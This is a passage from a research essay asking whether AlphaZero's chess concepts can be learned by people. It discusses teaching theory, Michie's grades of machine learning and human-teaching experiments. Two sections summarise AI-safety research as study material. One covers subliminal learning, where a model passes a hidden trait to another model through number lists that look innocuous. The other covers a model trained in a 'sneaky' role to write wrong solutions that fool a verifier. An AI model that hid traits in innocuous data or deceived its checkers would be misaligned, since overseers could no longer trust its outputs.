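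The comparison with students trained on random positions is more informative. Students trained on prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes, as we would expect if the prototypes share an idea. But they also improved more on random positions, which suggests that prototypes are partly just better training for chess in general, and that some of the gain is unrelated to the particular concept.

Schut and colleagues ran another check that helps to separate the two. A student that has learned one concept should improve more on concepts linked to that one in their graph of related concepts than on unlinked ones. Because some concepts are easier than others, they subtracted the scores of a student trained on random data. The improvement was still significantly larger on linked concepts. This is decent evidence that students learn something specific, although it can't show that they learn what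 a person would call the concept.

It is also unclear what the student lacked at the start. In the published training curves, the student is a checkpoint from after 16,000 training iterations. In the networks that McGrath and colleagues studied, many human concepts became detectable in a burst of learning after about 32,000 steps, and opening play developed rapidly around the same time. If the two training schedules are comparable, the student came from before this burst. It may have disagreed with the teacher because it was still weak at ordinary chess, whereas a grandmaster who misses the same move lacks something much subtler.

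Finally, the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, which does not always mean playing better. In one puzzle from the grandmaster study, AlphaZero plays a pawn move, g4, that forces a draw. The grandmaster accepted that the position was drawn but considered g4 the wrong choice in practice, because other moves kept some winning chances at no risk. A student that copies g4 still gets full credit. Similarly, a student could copy its teacher's usual openings, which differ between training runs, and appear to have learned a concept.

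### Why the number of examples depends on the learner

Even if a student network really has learned a concept, a person might not be able to. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching another AI agent may be inherently different from teaching humans. We can't tell from their data how different the two are, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the student test. To know whether the test predicts human learning, we would also need to know how people do on concepts that failed it.

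There is a theoretical reason to expect differences. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs. In their setting a concept *c* is a rule that answers yes or no for each possible instance, and the learner starts with a set *C* of rules that might be correct. The teacher shows labeled examples until only one rule in *C* fits them all. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest rule in the set, if the teacher chooses the examples as well as possible:

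TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (the length of the shortest list of examples that only *c* fits)

Suppose the teacher wants to convey the rule "numbers above 50" for the numbers from 1 to 100. If the learner considers only rules of the form "numbers above *n*", two examples are enough: 50 is a no and 51 is a yes. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same kind of threshold to show how much a teacher helps. Without a teacher, a learner who chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the possibilities each time and needs up to seven questions. A learner who sees random numbers needs 150 draws on average before both 50 and 51 have turned up.

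If the learner instead thinks that any set of numbers might be the answer, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, and the teacher has to show all 100 numbers, because after 99 examples two sets still fit, one with the last number and one without it. The rule and the teacher are the same as before, but the lesson is 50 times as long.

A much smaller difference between learners can have a similar effect. Suppose a learner believes that at most one of the 64 squares on a chessboard is dangerous. To teach "no square is dangerous", the teacher has to go through all 64, because any square left out might be the exception. But if the learner is sure that exactly one square is dangerous, the teacher only has to show that square. The first learner considers just one more rule than the second, who considers 64. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, removing one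 particular rule brings it down to one.

A concept may have a short description and still be impractical to teach through prototypes alone. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) studied formulas that combine yes-or-no features using only "and" and "or". He proved that the number of examples a teacher needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the formulas are fairly short.

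These results concern exact learning of yes-or-no rules, and we can't use them to calculate how many prototypes a chess concept needs. A student network can also improve without ruling out every alternative. But the results show that whether a concept can be taught from a few examples depends on the learner as well as the concept.

In chess, a difference in prior expectations could favor either the grandmaster or the network. Grandmasters begin with strong expectations about which ideas matter, such as controlling the center, developing pieces and keeping the king safe. If AlphaZero's concept is a small variation on one of these ideas, a grandmaster might learn it from a few puzzles while a network needs hundreds. If the concept lies outside everything the grandmaster considers, more examples may not help, just as a learner who considers only thresholds will never arrive at "even numbers",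 however many examples the teacher provides.

### When teacher and student have a shared origin

Goldman and Kearns also had to prevent a kind of cheating. A teacher and learner could agree in advance that the first number shown is the threshold. A single example, 50, would then convey the rule whatever its label, but anyone who didn't know the code would learn very little from it. Goldman and Kearns therefore require examples that work for every learner who considers the same rules and accepts only those that fit the examples.

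AlphaZero's student is an earlier version of its teacher, so both started from the same random weights and had the same early training. Experiments with language models suggest that a model can pass information to another model with the same origin that a model with a different origin might not pick up.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favorite animal. The copy names cats more often than it did before training, although a person reading the lists would find nothing about cats.

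Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's activations along this direction, and training on the number lists pushes the student's activations along nearly the same one. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher as it wrote the lists, nearly all the effect disappeared. They also found that students pick up random directions this way, although these give the student no recognizable trait.

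*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) helps explain why. It shows that if Δ is the direction added to the teacher, then near the starting point, training on the teacher's output pushes the student toward *F*Δ, where *F* is a matrix that depends on the task. The matrix can stretch some parts of Δ and shrink others, but it can't reverse the overall direction. For example, if Δ is (1, 1) and *F* multiplies the first entry by 4 and the second by 0.1, the push is toward (4, 0.1). The student learns the first part quickly and the second slowly, whatever the examples are about.

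If something similar happens in chess, training on prototypes could make the student more like AlphaZero in general, even in positions where the concept plays no part. Some of the student's gain in matching the teacher's moves on the test set would then come through a channel that people can't use. This is an inference from language models. The experiments described here did not look for subliminal learning in AlphaZero, and there are several reasons to doubt that the effect is large.

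The comparison student, which trains on random positions, has the same origin, so any general pull toward the teacher should help it too. That pull can't easily explain why prototypes work better, unless prototypes produce a stronger pull. The prototype-trained student's larger gains on random positions are consistent with a stronger pull, but they are equally consistent with prototypes containing more instructive chess.

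The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained the whole model instead of a small add-on (the "LoRA" in their title). It also depended on the wording around the task. In one setup, a student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same introductory text as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had none. Schut and colleagues mention no such add-on for their chess students, so the effect is less of a concern there if Nief and colleagues' finding holds in general.

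Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model, even when they trained all of its parameters. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group.

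| What the Pythia teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting numbers, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not the starting numbers | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

So when students train on text the teacher wrote, a shared origin isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Tang and colleagues also ran a version where the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which is closer to how AlphaZero teaches. In that version, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage, and a few hundred different texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. This gives us much less reason to think a small set of prototypes is safe just because published demonstrations of subliminal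 learning typically use tens of thousands of examples.

Much of the signal in that version came from the probabilities. The texts did not mention the teacher's favorite animal, but the teacher gave animal words higher probabilities than an ordinary model would. When the researchers excluded those words from the student's training, the effect dropped sharply. In chess, the corresponding signal would be the probabilities AlphaZero gives to moves it doesn't play. The student network trains on all of these probabilities, while the grandmasters saw only the main lines.

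Tang and colleagues also used earlier and later checkpoints of the same model as teachers and students, the closest parallel to AlphaZero and its student. Teachers from late in training passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000 of 143,000, although teachers from step 2,000 did influence late students. The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up developed at different times. If chess networks behave similarly, an early student might fail to absorb a good concept, and the filter would wrongly reject it.

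### When a smaller model was a good guide to people

There is also some evidence that a weaker network can stand in for a person. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. They first trained a large model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

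The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the large model for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also had the large model play a "sneaky" role, rewarding it for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and used these solutions to train a better verifier in the next round. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the large model's honest solutions. Nobody had trained the model on human judgments of clarity, so making its solutions easier for the small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

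The size of the verifier mattered. The main experiments used one with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The solutions were also hard to read when the verifier was as large as the model it was checking, although the answers were good. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed these problems. Still, the results suggest that a description of a good stand-in should specify how much weaker it is than the teacher.

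In another version, the researchers rewarded the large model only for convincing the verifier, not for being right or wrong. The verifiers still became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human part of this experiment was a pilot with design flaws, but it weakly suggests that progress with a small model may not carry over to people.

The large model trained to write clearer solutions also solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reduces this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves experiments with people to future work.

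It isn't obvious how far this supports the chess test. Checking a solution is easier than learning an idea and applying it elsewhere. The math models had also learned from human writing, so a small verifier shared a language and many habits of explanation with people, while AlphaZero's student had never seen a human game. I therefore expect a small language model to be a better guide to human readers than an early AlphaZero checkpoint is to grandmasters.

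### What a better student would look like

A better student would not share its teacher's origin. The simplest choice is a checkpoint from another training run of AlphaZero, which would start from different random numbers. If the same concepts passed the test with both this student and the original one, a shared origin could not be the main reason they passed. A network such as Maia-2, which learned from human games, would be less like AlphaZero and more like people.

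The student should also get only the information that people get. It receives AlphaZero's probabilities for every move, on what may be hundreds of positions, while a grandmaster studies four puzzles per concept. Researchers could give the student the same four puzzles and the same lines of play. Changing the origin alone may not be enough, since Tang and colleagues found that full probabilities transfer preferences between unrelated models too. Showing only the chosen moves may not be enough either, because a shared origin had the strongest effect when students were shown only those moves. Making both changes would remove more of the ways the student could learn from AlphaZero that people can't.

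Before any teaching, the student should make human-like mistakes. In the Qc1 position, a student that chooses Rxh5, as most players do, is a plausible stand-in for a person. A student that would give away a rook also disagrees with AlphaZero, so the current rule can't distinguish between the two students.

How much the student can search also matters. During the test, it picks a move from the network's initial output, without looking ahead. A person who learns a risky plan still has to calculate whether it works in the position on the board. Schut and colleagues describe a puzzle where AlphaZero activates its queen with Qa1, a move that is safe only if Black's attack on the other side fails. A network can learn to play Qa1 by imitation, but a grandmaster would have to work through the attack first. Researchers could let the student search a few hundred moves, roughly what a grandmaster considers,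 and score it on its results from the position instead of its agreement with AlphaZero. This would limit applying a concept as well as learning it, as the cognitive window does.

Even then, someone would have to compare the student's results with people's, including on concepts the student failed to learn. If grandmasters learned six of ten concepts that the student had absorbed and five of ten that it had not, the test would be nearly useless for predicting what people can learn, though it might still be a good way to discard accidental vectors.

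## The view that only people's performance shows what people can learn

Anyone who doubts that a student network can stand in for a person could test people directly. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, turned this idea into a standard for machine learning in the 1980s. A program meets the highest level of his standard only if it teaches people what it has learned and they then perform better.

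Industrial accidents shaped Michie's thinking as much as games did. *The Creative Computer* (Michie, 1984) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where 100 to 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes and the operators couldn't tell what was wrong. It also describes a Dutch steel mill where new automation lowered productivity below that of plants with traditional controls. The operators didn't understand how the controlling computer made its decisions, so they stood back and stepped in late. Michie concluded that a powerful system can leave people worse off if they can't follow it.

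### The human window

Michie arranges programs on a scale from those that look up their answers to those that calculate them. At one end, a program looks everything up, for example in a table that stores the best move for every position of a chess endgame. If a player asks why a move is right, the only answer is that the table contains it. At the other end, a program stores little and works through a branching tree of possibilities. It can list every step, but the tree may have a million positions, too many for any person to take in.

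The human window is the narrow band in between, where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can manage. Michie had used the term since at least 1982, when he put it in the subtitle of *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II*.

For example, someone could multiply two-digit numbers by memorizing all 8,100 products, but that takes too much memory. They could also work out 47 × 86 by adding 47 eighty-six times, but that takes too much calculation. The method that schools teach needs only a small multiplication table and a few additions, so it falls inside the window.

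Michie treated a program's strength as separate from its place on this scale. A strong program could in principle be inside the window, but he expected designers to build programs outside it, because machines have far more memory and speed than people and the most efficient program will use them. He was willing to give up some performance to keep programs inside the window.

He also doubted that a friendlier display would help. He compared it to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view. In his view, the program itself had to store its knowledge in a form that people use. If he is right, AlphaZero as a whole will be hard to explain. This is less of a problem for Schut and colleagues, because a single concept taken from the network could fit inside the window even though the whole network doesn't.

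### Three grades of machine learning

Michie set out his three grades in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate them as follows:

- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone.

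The last grade's comparison with self-study is easy to overlook. People improve with practice, so a higher score after a lesson doesn't show that the lesson helped. *Learning to Play* (2026) omits the comparison and describes ultra-strong AI only as able to teach its hypothesis to a human.

The same book rates AlphaGo as weak, and AlphaZero would presumably get the same grade, since it outputs moves and evaluations instead of rules. Taken literally, the grades imply that AlphaZero could never be ultra-strong, however much grandmasters learned from it, because it doesn't meet the requirement for the middle grade. That seems too strict, because people can learn from well-chosen examples, and we can measure whether they did without first requiring the machine to give rules.

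Symbolic form does not guarantee that people can follow a system. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) mentions an expert system at Siemens with more than 30,000 rules. Nobody could keep all those rules in mind, even if they could read any one of them.

Michie points out in the same article that trained experts can't observe the mental procedures behind their skill, and often can't say what they did to get something right. Asking them what they have learned would therefore miss much of what they know, which is a good reason to measure performance instead.

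### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that a system met the ultra-strong standard. They thought the main obstacle was the lack of a measurable definition of comprehension. Their definition resembles a school reading test. A group of people study a program briefly, then classify new cases without looking at it again. The program's comprehensibility for that group is their average accuracy.

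The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates who knew some logic and Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. They read about an invented branch of chemistry and saw examples of a hidden concept called "exothermic". The concept had the same structure as "grandparent", in which two steps lead from one thing to the other and each step can be one of two kinds, like "father of" and "mother of". A learning system called Metagol had worked out the rules from the examples.

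One group of 22 students first tried to find the concept themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was correct. The researchers excluded that student from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 on a similar test after seeing Metagol's rules.

The other 21 students did an unrelated task first and then saw the rules straight away. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. So the first group's earlier work on the examples can't account for most of its gain.

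The effect is large and clearly shows that people can use a rule they couldn't find. But everyone already has the concept of a grandparent, and the students failed to find it only because unfamiliar labels disguised it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about concepts that are new to people.

The test may also have been easier than the definition implies. In a companion experiment on family relations, the rules appeared again next to the first question. If the chemistry test worked the same way, the students could consult the rules as they answered, and part of their score reflects how well they followed instructions.

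The companion experiment also gives a hint of how people make sense of a machine's rules. Its 78 students saw definitions without meaningful names and had to say what each one meant. For "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, and the 39 who named it incorrectly averaged 3.08. Recognizing the relation may have helped students answer the questions, but Muggleton and colleagues note that being good at the questions may also have helped them recognize the relation. If people understand rules partly by matching them to concepts they already have, a machine concept with no human counterpart will be harder for them, even if its rules are just as short.

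### The cognitive window

Explanations can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect of what a machine has learned as

*E* = (accuracy after the machine's explanation) − (accuracy after self-study)

An explanation is beneficial if *E* is positive and harmful if *E* is negative. Suppose both groups start at 50%, the machine-taught group reaches 60% and the self-taught group reaches 70%. Both groups have improved, but the explanation was harmful because people would have learned more without it.

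To predict when this happens, the researchers propose a cognitive window with two bounds, one on learning a theory and one on applying it. Here a theory is a set of rules, which they call clauses.

The bound on learning treats a person as someone who searches through possible theories for one that fits. Each clause follows one of *m* templates and has a conclusion and at most *j* conditions. The learner fills each of these 1 + *j* places with one of *p* known terms. That allows *m* × *p*^(1+*j*) different clauses. If *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can grasp, the bound is

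*B* = *m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

Ai and colleagues estimated that *n* was four for a group of students. With four templates, two terms and at most two conditions per clause, the bound is 4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576 theories. For a more mixed group recruited online, they estimated that *n* was two, which lowers the bound to 1,024. They conjecture that an explanation will do harm if the theory comes from a space larger than the group's bound. A theory of seven clauses built from the same parts comes from a space of about 34 billion theories.

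The figure of a million theories is better read as an index of how hard a theory is to learn, since presumably no student considers a million theories one by one. It depends almost entirely on *n*, which researchers have to estimate from people.

The bound on applying a theory concerns the work a person does afterwards. The researchers write each step as a logical expression and score its parts. The name of a relation or a variable scores one point, and a constant scores one point per character. They then add up the points for every expression a person would have to go through.

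Their example is a single move in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A board costs 10, made up of 1 for the word "board" and 1 for each of the nine squares. The steps are:

| Step | Count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which board can follow from this one | "move" (1) + current board (10) + unknown board (1) | 12 |
| Find an answer | "move" (1) + current board (10) + new board (10) | 21 |
| Confirm that the search has succeeded | "true" (1) | 1 |
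| Total | | 34 |

The researchers conjecture that an explanation will help only if the total work it takes is less than the work of solving the problem directly, using the fewest basic terms needed. In noughts and crosses, the direct solution needs only two terms, one for what counts as a move and one for what counts as a win.

A theory can beat the direct solution if it contains a shortcut. The shortcut in this study uses "pairs", which are two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player who searches directly for a win in two moves has to imagine each move, each reply and each next move. With the shortcut, the player looks for a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one of the pairs.

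Both conjectures describe ways an explanation can fail, but neither implies that an explanation inside the window will help. For example, a theory could be short and take little effort to apply but still confuse people because it is poorly worded.

### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tried to teach noughts and crosses itself in three trials, one each with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The explanations had no consistent effect in any group. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well to improve and the pupils had more information than they could take in.

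They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses exactly, but few people would notice.

Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine others, and then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were right. The machine-taught group also saw text and pictures based on rules that a program called MIPlain had learned, including an explanation of why the wrong moves failed.

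The researchers recruited 90 people online and analyzed the 58 whose first scores were within one standard deviation of the average, 29 in each group. This left out people who had no room to improve and people who may have been struggling with the interface.

| Positions | Is the rule short enough for this group? | Is the rule cheaper to apply than the direct solution? | Effect of the explanations |
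|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Yes | No, the cost is the same | None observed |
| Win in two moves | Yes | Yes | Help (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | No, it has seven clauses | Yes | Harm (*p* = 0.005) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The cognitive window predicts this pattern. A correct explanation can make people play worse. A person who remembers half of a long rule may do worse with it than with common sense.

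But there is reason to be cautious about this result. The researchers inferred the limit of two clauses from what participants wrote about their own moves, including how much of the three-move rule they managed to describe, so it is unsurprising that this rule exceeded the limit. A more convincing test would measure the limit in one game and use it to predict which explanations do harm in another.

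The two *p*-values are also less comparable than they look. The one for two-move wins compares the two groups after training. The researchers describe the harm on three-move wins as a fall in the machine-taught group's own score, although their definition of harm compares the two groups. Because they tested three kinds of position, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require *p* to be below about 0.017, which the result for harm meets but the result for help does not.

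The figure of 1,048,576 comes from too few students to settle these doubts. Of the thirteen participants, all from the University of Bamberg, nine had middling first scores. Dropouts had left this group uneven, with two self-taught students and seven machine-taught ones. Their results varied widely and showed no significant effect.

### How the order and wording of a lesson change the result

People may be able to learn a concept in parts when it is too long to learn at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly combining shorter sorted lists. People with no programming background used a balance scale to compare the weights of fruit. Some learned to merge two ordered sets before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first.

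People who started with merging were better at sorting. Some of them rediscovered "divide and conquer", the strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones. When they had also seen explanations from a machine-learned program, they adapted their strategies and performed better still.

The formula for the learning bound suggests why the order of lessons matters. Suppose a strategy takes seven clauses built from two terms and so belongs to a space of about 34 billion theories. If people first learn one part of the strategy well enough to use it as a third term, they might need only three more clauses. The remaining space has 4³ × 3⁹, or about 1.3 million, theories, so the second lesson is much easier.

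Experts wrote the templates for the explanations in these experiments by hand, which takes a lot of work for each new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the writing with language models. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit, and the lesson was to choose the test that divides the possibly faulty parts most evenly. With eight such parts, a test that divides them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that separates a single part from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits.

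A learning system produced logic programs that captured this strategy, and language models turned the programs into plain English. Three language models then scored the explanations, although two of the three had written some of them. The researchers checked the best ones for errors. The scoring models rated the new explanations above the hand-made templates from the Island Game and merge sort studies.

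People did not learn significantly more by reading the models' explanations. Of 144 participants, 40 studied alone, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. All trained on circuits and then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

In an exploratory analysis of the 56 participants who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations did significantly better on circuits than both other groups. The experts had kept to the main decision rule, while the models had written longer and more structured texts. The researchers looked at this subgroup only after the planned analysis had found nothing, so the finding needs to be tested in another trial.

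The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones might well write better lessons. The scoring models' failure is more relevant here. They scored the new explanations higher than templates that had already helped people learn, which is the best evidence in these experiments for Michie's insistence on measuring people. It doesn't rule out all substitutes, since Kirchner and colleagues found that a small model could be a useful guide to how easily people check a solution, although they had to test people to find this out.

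### Better performance without understanding

In the Island Game, someone could memorize "make two pairs and leave the opponent none" and win without knowing why it works. Ai and colleagues asked participants to explain some of their moves, and gave top marks to answers that stated the cause, which is that the opponent can't win in one turn and can block only one pair. They rated no explanation of a three-move win as high quality. Yet about half of the moves that the online participants tried to explain were correct, as were about 70% of those that the students tried to explain.

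These people may have known more than they could say, as Michie's experts do, or they may have picked some good moves for bad reasons. A score on similar positions can't show which is true, but a change in the rules might. If the opponent could place two marks per turn, two pairs would no longer guarantee a win. A player who understood the reason for the rule would drop it, while one who had only memorized it would keep using it and lose. The water-pipe and number-search questions in the 2025 trial had a similar purpose. They changed the surface of the problem but kept the reasoning the same.

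A concept can count as humanly learnable even if people only memorize a rule for it. Whether that matters depends on what we want from the concept. Memorizing the rule may be enough for a chess player who wants to win more games, but it isn't enough for a power plant supervisor, who has to notice when the usual rule no longer applies.

Scientific research allows a harder test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in experiments and revised them. Adam expressed its hypotheses in logic, so it would probably reach Michie's middle grade. To reach the top grade, a system like Adam would have to teach scientists something that lets them solve problems they couldn't before.

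It is hard to solve a new research problem by memorizing a rule, so such problems test understanding better than repeated questions of one kind. The test still needs a comparison group, because scientists sometimes solve a problem just by spending another six months on it. This group should get the same data and the same time, but not the AI system's lessons. The scientists who had the lessons should also work on the problem without the AI system, or the test will measure what they can do with its help.

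A discovery could fail this test and still be true. King thinks AI systems could study things too complicated for unaided human science, and some of their findings may be correct and useful without improving any scientist's own ability.

### Why a failed lesson proves little

If people improve more after a lesson than after self-study, we know that people like them can learn at least something from it. If they don't improve, the concept may be beyond them, but it's also possible that the lesson was poor, that they already knew the concept, that they were tired, or that the test had too few questions to detect a gain.

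The trials above include most of these cases. The explanations of noughts and crosses had no consistent effect, but adults can clearly learn the game. On three-move wins, one explanation, given once to people in an unfamiliar version of the game, made their performance worse. That isn't evidence that people can't learn such wins, since many learn to play the game perfectly through practice.

To argue that people can't learn a concept, researchers would need to try several good lessons, in different orders and with enough practice. They could also teach the participants a second concept of similar length that is new to them but that other people have learned. If the same kind of lesson works for the second concept and repeatedly fails for the first, the teaching method is less likely to be the cause of the failure.

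### Learnable by whom, how quickly and with what help

A claim that people can learn a concept is incomplete without specifying which people. The students in the 2018 experiment could read Prolog, but the experiment's rules would have baffled most of the public. Ai and colleagues do this explicitly by defining their learning bound for a particular group.

An average can mislead even within a group. If five people gain 20 points from an explanation and five lose 20, the average explanatory effect is zero, although the explanation affected everyone greatly. Researchers who want to know whether any person can learn a machine concept should therefore check individual results and retest the people who improved, since some will have improved by luck.

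Whether people learn a concept also depends on how much time they have. The Island Game experiment lasted about an hour, and the chemistry experiment took about 20 minutes, but people learn chess, mathematics and languages over years. A concept that nobody learns in an hour might be learnable in a month, and it would be wrong to give both results the same label.

Performance also depends on aids, so a claim that people can learn a concept should state which aids they had during the lesson and the test. When Muggleton and colleagues ran a pilot on paper, about a third of the students made notes, so they had less to remember. Anyone with a calculator and a few minutes could apply the 200-term pawn formula, which is useless to a player at the board. With a chess program, a beginner could find AlphaZero's Qc1 without learning anything.

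## The view that inscrutable means too costly to compute

A player with unlimited time and memory would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero, because the rules of chess already settle which moves are best in every position. On this view, AlphaZero's ideas look inscrutable because they come from more computation than people can repeat, not because they are foreign to people.

### What the rules already settle

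Every chess game ends eventually, and the rules give the result of every finished game, so we can work backward from the end. If the player to move can reach a position that they win, the current position is a win. If every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, it is a loss. Otherwise it is a draw. Repeating this step, which game theorists call minimax, gives every position a value, including the starting position. A short program can describe the procedure, but chess has far too many continuations for any computer to finish running it.

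*Belief and Incompleteness* describes two hypothetical computer agents about to play chess. One asks whether the other knows the rules. The other does, so both conclude that it must also know whether White can force a win, and they see no reason to play. They wrongly assume that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

People often make the opposite mistake and miss what follows from facts they already know. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a weak chess player who allows a checkmate in two moves. Someone could explain afterward that the bishop moves to a certain square, the player has two replies, and each allows mate. The player already knew how the bishop moves and which replies were legal, so the explanation contains no new facts. Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance, and adds that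 people can often combine two or three such facts but fail with seven or eight.

A grandmaster who misses Qc1 may be in the same situation on a larger scale. They would understand each move in AlphaZero's analysis, but there are too many moves to put together.

The argument from the rules also applies to human knowledge. The rules of chess determine that a king and queen can force mate against a lone king, but people still had to work out how. If AlphaZero's ideas aren't knowledge because they follow from the rules, then neither is anything grandmasters know about good play. It makes more sense to accept that computation can produce knowledge, in people and in machines.

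*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a definition that allows this. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although both answers contain the same fact. The essay suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. By that standard, AlphaZero knows a lot that a person who knows only the rules does not. To say how much, we need a measure of information that depends on how much computing the observer can do.

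### Why the usual measures say AlphaZero learned almost nothing

Claude Shannon's measure, entropy, is the average surprise in an outcome:

H(*X*) = Σ P(*x*) log₂ [1 / P(*x*)]

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The rules of chess determine the value of each position, so that value has zero entropy. Applying a fixed procedure *f* can't raise entropy: H(*f*(*X*)) ≤ H(*X*). AlphaZero's training uses random numbers, but a computer can generate these from a short seed, in which case the trained network has no more entropy than the seed.

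The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A table of the best move in every chess position would be too large to store, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program could print it by running minimax. The trained network also has a short description, which consists of the rules, the training method and the seed.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think these verdicts are wrong. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any person. They attribute the error to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

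### Structure within a time limit

Their alternative, epiplexity, is the amount of structure in data that an observer with limited computation can extract. Take all the programs that can generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within a time limit *T*. Among these, choose the program *P*\* that makes this total as small as possible:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is small if the program predicts well. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, S_T(*X*). The value of the other term for *P*\* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(*X*), which measures how random the data look to this observer.

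Suppose someone has labeled a set of chess positions as wins or draws, and a program has to predict the labels from the positions. The candidates below are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Runs within the limit? | Total for 1,000 positions | Total for 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both labels equal probability | 20 | Yes | 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 | 10,020 |
| A short rule, right 90% of the time | 150 | Yes | 150 + 469 = 619 | 4,840 |
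| A longer rule, right 99% of the time | 600 | Yes | 600 + 81 = 681 | 1,408 |
| Search to the end of the game | 80 | No | 80 + 0 = 80 | 80 |

For 1,000 positions, the short rule has the lowest total among the programs that are fast enough, so the epiplexity is 150 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits. For 10,000 positions, the longer rule saves more bits than its extra length adds, and the epiplexity rises to 600 bits. A limited observer uses these rules of thumb in place of a search. An observer with enough time to search would need neither rule, and for that observer the epiplexity is only 80 bits and nothing looks random.

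Two examples with strings of bits show why epiplexity has to separate structure from randomness. A million-bit string that is equally likely to be 010101… or 101010… has little structure and little randomness, because a very short program describes it and one more bit identifies the version. If every bit instead comes from a fair coin, the best program gives all strings the same probability. That program is also very short, so there is again almost no structure, but the randomness is a million bits.

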